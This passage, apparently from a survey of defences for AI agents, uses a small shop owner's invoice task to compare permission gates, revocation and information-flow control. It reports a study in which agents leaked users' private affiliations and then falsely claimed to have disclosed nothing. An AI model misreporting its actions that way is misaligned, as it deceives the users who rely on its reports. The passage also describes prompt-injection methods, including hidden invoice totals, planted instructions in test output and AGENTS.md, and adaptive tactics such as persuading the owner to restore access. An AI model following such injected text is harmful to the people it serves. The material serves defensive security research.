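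Other parts of a monitor are also open to attack. Narisetty and colleagues report that the designers of CaMeL, which tracks where an agent's data came from, found two ways to leak information past it. They also warn that a user may paste an attacker's text into her own request. Software that derives the policy from that request will then treat the attacker's words as the user's. Hossen cites work in which a person's approval became attached to a different operation, and an attack in which a compromised page process took control of a browser's agent.

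Few of the zero failure rates reported for monitors come from attacks like this. If software checks every handle against a list of live grants, a closed handle will fail unless the code has a bug. Ten refusals in ten attempts show that the code worked in those cases, but not whether an attacker can bypass the check or change the list.

The samples are also small. If the six stale writes were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 46 per cent even though none succeeded, based on the 95 per cent interval that Hossen uses. With no successes in ten, the limit would be 31 per cent. But the researchers chose the cases rather than sampling them at random, and repeating the same cases would add little. Testing a wider range of attacks would be more useful.

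In most of these studies, the people who designed the defence also chose or built the test. Hossen wrote the pages and ran the service. For most of Santos-Grueiro's results, the same contract defined both what PORTICO should block and what the scorer counted as a violation, though he kept separate scoring files for the tests of closed grants. Suresh and Gao used other people's attacks but wrote their policies from the benchmarks' own descriptions of tools and tasks. A site owner writing such a policy for real customers would know less about what those customers would ask.

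The experiments cover different parts of the claim about revocation:

| Experiment | Signed-in web session | Access withdrawn during the task | Text that manipulates the model | Attack adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossen's gate | Yes, simulated | No | Yes | No |
| PORTICO | No | Yes | Yes, in some tests | No |
| AgentCap | No | Only after anomalies | Yes | No |
| Optional Traps | No | Yes, after an alert | No, the agent is the attacker | No |
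| Progent, as tested by Narisetty and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes, one template |

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that combines a live web session, revocation midway through the task and an attacker who adapts the injection to the defence, though one may exist elsewhere. Such a study would have to let the attacker try tactics that a fixed injection does not cover. For example, the attacker could instruct the agent to schedule the invoice before the owner withdraws permission, look for a second route to the same form after the first refusal, or write a final message to persuade her to grant access again.

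## What harm can an agent still do within its permitted authority?

Even if the monitor blocks every action outside the shop owner's grant and applies each revocation immediately, a manipulated agent can still harm her through the actions she has allowed. For example, it could pay the intended supplier the wrong amount, and revoking its access afterwards would not recover the money.

### The right supplier and the wrong amount

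Suppose the owner now lets the agent pay the stationery supplier's invoices as well as record them. The March invoice is for £120, but a hidden line in the email gives the total as £480. If the monitor checks only whether the agent may use the payment tool, it allows the £480 payment.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls that check capability gating, where a "capability" is a tool the agent can call, not a reference to a particular resource. He contrasts it with per-call authorisation, which decides whether the agent may make this call, with these values, for this user. Checking the format of the values is not enough, because an attacker's account number has the same format as the supplier's.

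The audit covered the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. By default, all three limited which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in a call against a policy before carrying it out. Developers can add such a check. Stripe's toolkit also relies on the limits of the user's API key, but within those limits it passed on whatever amount and customer the model supplied. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

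His alternative, ScopeGate, allows a call only if it passes four checks:

1. The operator's policy lists the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, are on the operator's approved lists.
3. The amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. An action that must not happen twice has an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request.

Any error also leads to a refusal. No part of the policy may come from a model, even one that ran before the task began.

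| Test | Unauthorised calls | Calls that ScopeGate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared variations, such as altered account numbers and strange amounts | 48 | 0 |
| A model that revised its attack after each refusal, over 40 rounds | 29 | 0 |
| A payment agent running on Latam-GPT | 10 | 0 |

ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. An earlier version had a bug, exposed by the prepared variations, that made it accept the special value "not a number" as an amount. Mellafe Zuvic designed both the gate and the tests, and the payments were simulated, so the zeros show only that the gate applies its own rules.

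ScopeGate would stop a payment to a stranger's account. But if the owner had set a ceiling of £500, it would allow the £480 payment, because the supplier is on the list. To catch the error, the policy would need the correct total from somewhere other than the email, such as the owner's purchase order. Otherwise the owner has to approve the exact payment, as in SUDP, and notice that the amount is wrong.

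### Different permissions for different helpers

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, also attach conditions to the values in a call. Their system, CapScope, is for coding agents. Each permission has two parts, written

Cap[e, φ]

where e is a kind of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and φ is a condition. A call to tool t with arguments a may go ahead if the agent holds a permission for which

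effect(t) = e and φ(a) is true

For example, a permission could let an agent write only to files in the `src` folder. Similarly, the shop owner might allow payments only to the stationery supplier, up to £150, which would stop the £480 payment but not one of £149.

A language model proposes permissions based on the user's request and the project's file names. Ordinary software checks the proposal and sets fixed limits before the agent reads any file. When the agent delegates work, each helper receives only some of the permissions.

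In the CapScope example, one helper runs tests and another repairs the code. An attacker has planted an instruction in the test results to change a security key in a source file. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow source edits, because the repair needs them. CapScope blocks the change because the helper that reads the test results has no permission to write.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with 75 runs for each arrangement. All the runs used one model, qwen3.5-flash.

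| Arrangement | Injected action took effect | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all helpers | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The comparison with the shared policy is the most informative, because it too was written for the particular task before the agent read anything hostile. CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared policy and let through far fewer attacks. It was slower, partly because agents often repeated requests it had refused.

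The three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents load automatically. An injected instruction can influence how an agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions the helper receives. A permission can also be broader than the subtask needs.

Even a precise permission can allow harm. The command that runs a project's tests also runs code from the project, including any that an attacker has added. An agent that may read one file and write another can copy a secret from the first into the second. Bouras and colleagues leave these cases to other defences, such as sandboxes.

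Splitting the invoice job between two helpers would have a similar limit. If one read the email and the other made the payment, an instruction in the email could not make the first helper pay anyone. But the first helper would still have to pass on the total, which could be false.

### Private facts revealed by a click

An agent can also disclose information without sending any text. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look up her role in her trade union's list of members and tells it not to share her personal details with any website. She then asks it to register her for a community event. The form lets people register through one of several organisations, including her union, or without one. Either option completes the task, but registering through the union reveals her membership to the event's website.

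Agents that had read the affiliation chose the matching option in 90.3 per cent of sessions. There was no attacker, and the event page had no question about which organisations the user belonged to.

The full study covered 20 kinds of private fact and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents revealed the fact in 61.1 per cent of the 7,630 sessions in which they had encountered it. They chose an option that revealed nothing in 31.2 per cent of those sessions, compared with 87.2 per cent when they had not visited the first site. The researchers varied the private fact and the order of the options, so a preference for a familiar name or the top of the list doesn't explain the difference.

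Some facts leaked much more than others. The researchers measured how much more often agents chose the matching option after learning a fact than they did by chance. The difference averaged 83 percentage points for personal attributes, account settings and links to particular items, such as a document the user owned, but only 2.6 points for the name of the user's bank. Sensitive affiliations, reading interests and sources of credit averaged between 53.6 and 57.5 points, so some affiliations leaked less than the union example suggests.

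The agents' statements about privacy were unreliable. In 1,383 sessions, an agent wrote in its memory that it would not share the fact, but it still revealed it in 56.7 per cent of them. In 34.5 per cent of the sessions with a leak, the agent ended by falsely claiming it had disclosed nothing personal. For example, Claude opened a help guide for Premium customers, which the website's log recorded, and then told the user it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open".

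A user who received such an assurance would have no reason to revoke anything, and revoking access would be too late anyway. If she withdrew access to the union's list after the agent had read it, the agent would still have her membership in its context. Once the agent had clicked, the event's website would have the information too. Clearing the agent's context between the two sites would prevent this leak, but the agent then couldn't do the invoice job.

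Shahriar and colleagues used simple websites they built themselves, and the agents kept their full history throughout each session. The rates might differ on real websites or with software that summarises the history.

### Following data through a task

A permission to click or pay takes no account of where the agent's information came from. Information-flow control, which SPIDES uses, adds this by labelling data with its sources and the parties who may receive it. The labels stay with the data when a program copies or combines it. If value v combines a and b, then

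sources(v) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(v) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

The combined value keeps every source, but only readers that both labels allow may receive it. For example, if only the owner and her union may receive her membership record, only they may receive a note that combines it with a public event address.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, applies this to agents that use tools. It divides the work between two models, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). It would handle the invoice payment as follows.

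1. A planning model reads the owner's request but not the email, and writes a short program.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the total from the email.
4. The interpreter labels the total with its source and readers, and checks them against a policy before it makes the payment.

The program might look like this:

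```
message = find_mail(supplier, "March invoice")
total = read_value("invoice total", message)
pay(supplier, total)
```

The email cannot add a line that forwards the owner's mail, because the planning model never reads it. But it can change `total`. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a policy that would prevent this:

always (pay ⇒ not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted))

This policy blocks both the false total of £480 and the correct total of £120, because the label records only that each number came from the supplier's email, not whether it is correct.

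CaMeLoT, which builds on CaMeL, checks the whole program before it runs. It could reject this plan before the agent opened the mailbox and report the problem to the planning model, which might then add a step for the owner's approval. The check handles loops conservatively and can reject some safe plans.

#### The cost in completed tasks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each. The SPIDES experiments compared browser agents with and without the defence. The SPIDES percentages below combine results for two groups of tasks.

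| System and model | Tasks | Completed without the checks | Completed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| SPIDES, GPT-5.6 Sol | Websites | about 91% | about 86% |
| SPIDES, GPT-5.6 Terra | Websites | about 88% | about 77% |
| SPIDES, Claude Sonnet 5 | Websites | about 89% | about 82% |

CaMeL's policies ruled out many of the banking tasks. SPIDES lost fewer tasks, partly because it could ask for approval and the simulated user approved every request. Two Claude Opus models completed at least as many tasks with SPIDES as without it, partly because hiding private text avoided some refusals by the provider's safety filters. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated model cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

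Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, which completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. Its planning model can accept an untrusted value for a particular use, but only before the agent reads anything from outside. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more, so Randori's apparent lead over CaMeL without its checks may be due to chance.

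Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. The same kind of attack succeeded against CaMeL in its designers' tests, and they consider it outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. The shop owner with the false total faces the same problem. When Garby and colleagues turned endorsement off, Randori blocked the attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks, because some required a payment based on a file.

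CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. Its planning model has to know the format of a tool's results before it sees them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, reports that developers had to add this format to every tool description. They can do this once for a fixed set of tools, but an unfamiliar web page has no such description. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simpler defences, such as filters, because CaMeL's model writes longer programs.

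#### Leaks without an attacker

SPIDES would not necessarily prevent the union leak. It is designed to stop attackers, so it allows private data to go to any website as long as nothing untrusted has influenced the action. If the operators of both sites had labelled their pages as trusted, SPIDES would let the agent register through the union.

Zverev and colleagues could require permission for every flow of private data. But once the agent had read the membership record, this stricter rule would also stop it from choosing to register without an organisation, since the record could have influenced that choice. SPIDES can avoid the problem by keeping the record behind a placeholder, if the agent can do its work without reading it.

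### Effects that outlast the grant

Some permitted actions continue to matter after the owner has revoked the agent's access.

| What the agent did with permission | What remains after revocation | What might reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a message | The recipient's copy | Nothing, though the owner can send a correction |
| Paid a supplier | The supplier's right or claim to the money | A refund, if the supplier or bank agrees |
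| Placed an order that timed out | Possibly an order | Cancellation, once the shop confirms that the order exists |
| Gave a bookkeeper access to the accounts | The bookkeeper's own login | Removal of that login by the owner |

When an order times out, the owner doesn't know whether there is anything to reverse. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and treating the money as possibly spent until the shop confirms the outcome.

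Giving someone access to an account can do more damage than making a single payment because that person can keep using the access. For example, a person the agent added to the accounts could read next month's payroll or add another user. The outside programs that Hossen's agents approved would also have had lasting access. A rule that revokes everything downstream of the agent covers only the grants recorded by the system that enforces it, so it might miss an ordinary login created by the accounting site.

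### Delay, undo, limits and review

The owner can reduce this kind of harm, but each remedy costs her time, money or attention.

| Remedy | Where it helps | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an action takes effect | Payments and messages she can check in time | Slower work, and a regular check of what is waiting |
| Undo | Draft entries, changed settings and some payments | Time to find and reverse the action, and perhaps fees |
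| Spending limit | Repeated or very large payments | Interruptions when a legitimate payment exceeds the limit |
| Review of new access | Added users, forwarding rules and connected programs | More approvals, and knowledge of who needs access |

A delay moves the commit point later. If the bank holds each payment for a day, the owner can cancel the £480 payment during that day, even after the agent has finished, but she has to look at the payment and recognise that it is wrong. The hold must also be in the bank's system, or in other software that the agent cannot instruct to release the money early. Delays work better for invoices due at the end of the month than for one-time codes that expire in minutes.

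Undoing an agent's action works best when the owner controls the record. She can delete a false invoice from her own accounts, but a refund depends on someone else. Zhou and Zhang note that a refund also cannot reverse a disclosure. The owner should revoke the agent's access before she starts undoing its actions, since an agent that still has its instructions may repeat the payment she has just reversed.

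A spending limit caps the loss without requiring anyone to recognise a bad payment. If each payment can be at most p, the agent makes n payments, and the total may not exceed T, then

loss ≤ min(n × p, T)

With a limit of £150 per payment and no limit on the total, ten payments could cost the owner £1,500. A monthly limit of £300 would reduce that to £300, but would also block the third of three legitimate £120 invoices.

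A limit on the total has to cover every agent working on the task. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user wants one item, and two purchasing agents each have permission to buy one. Both obey their limits, and the user receives two items. To prevent this, software has to check what remains of the shared limit and reserve it in a single step, before either agent places an order. Duplicate detection helps when an agent repeats the same request after a timeout. But an agent may instead split the order or try another shop, and duplicate detection then doesn't help because the service has no matching identifier.

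Reviewing new access requires more judgement. A request to add "Accounts Support" may look routine, and a busy owner may approve it. Giving new access an expiry date limits the damage if she makes a mistake, but she must then renew access for people who should keep it. Recording an invoice never requires a new user or a forwarding rule, so she can leave both out of the grant for that job and avoid the review.
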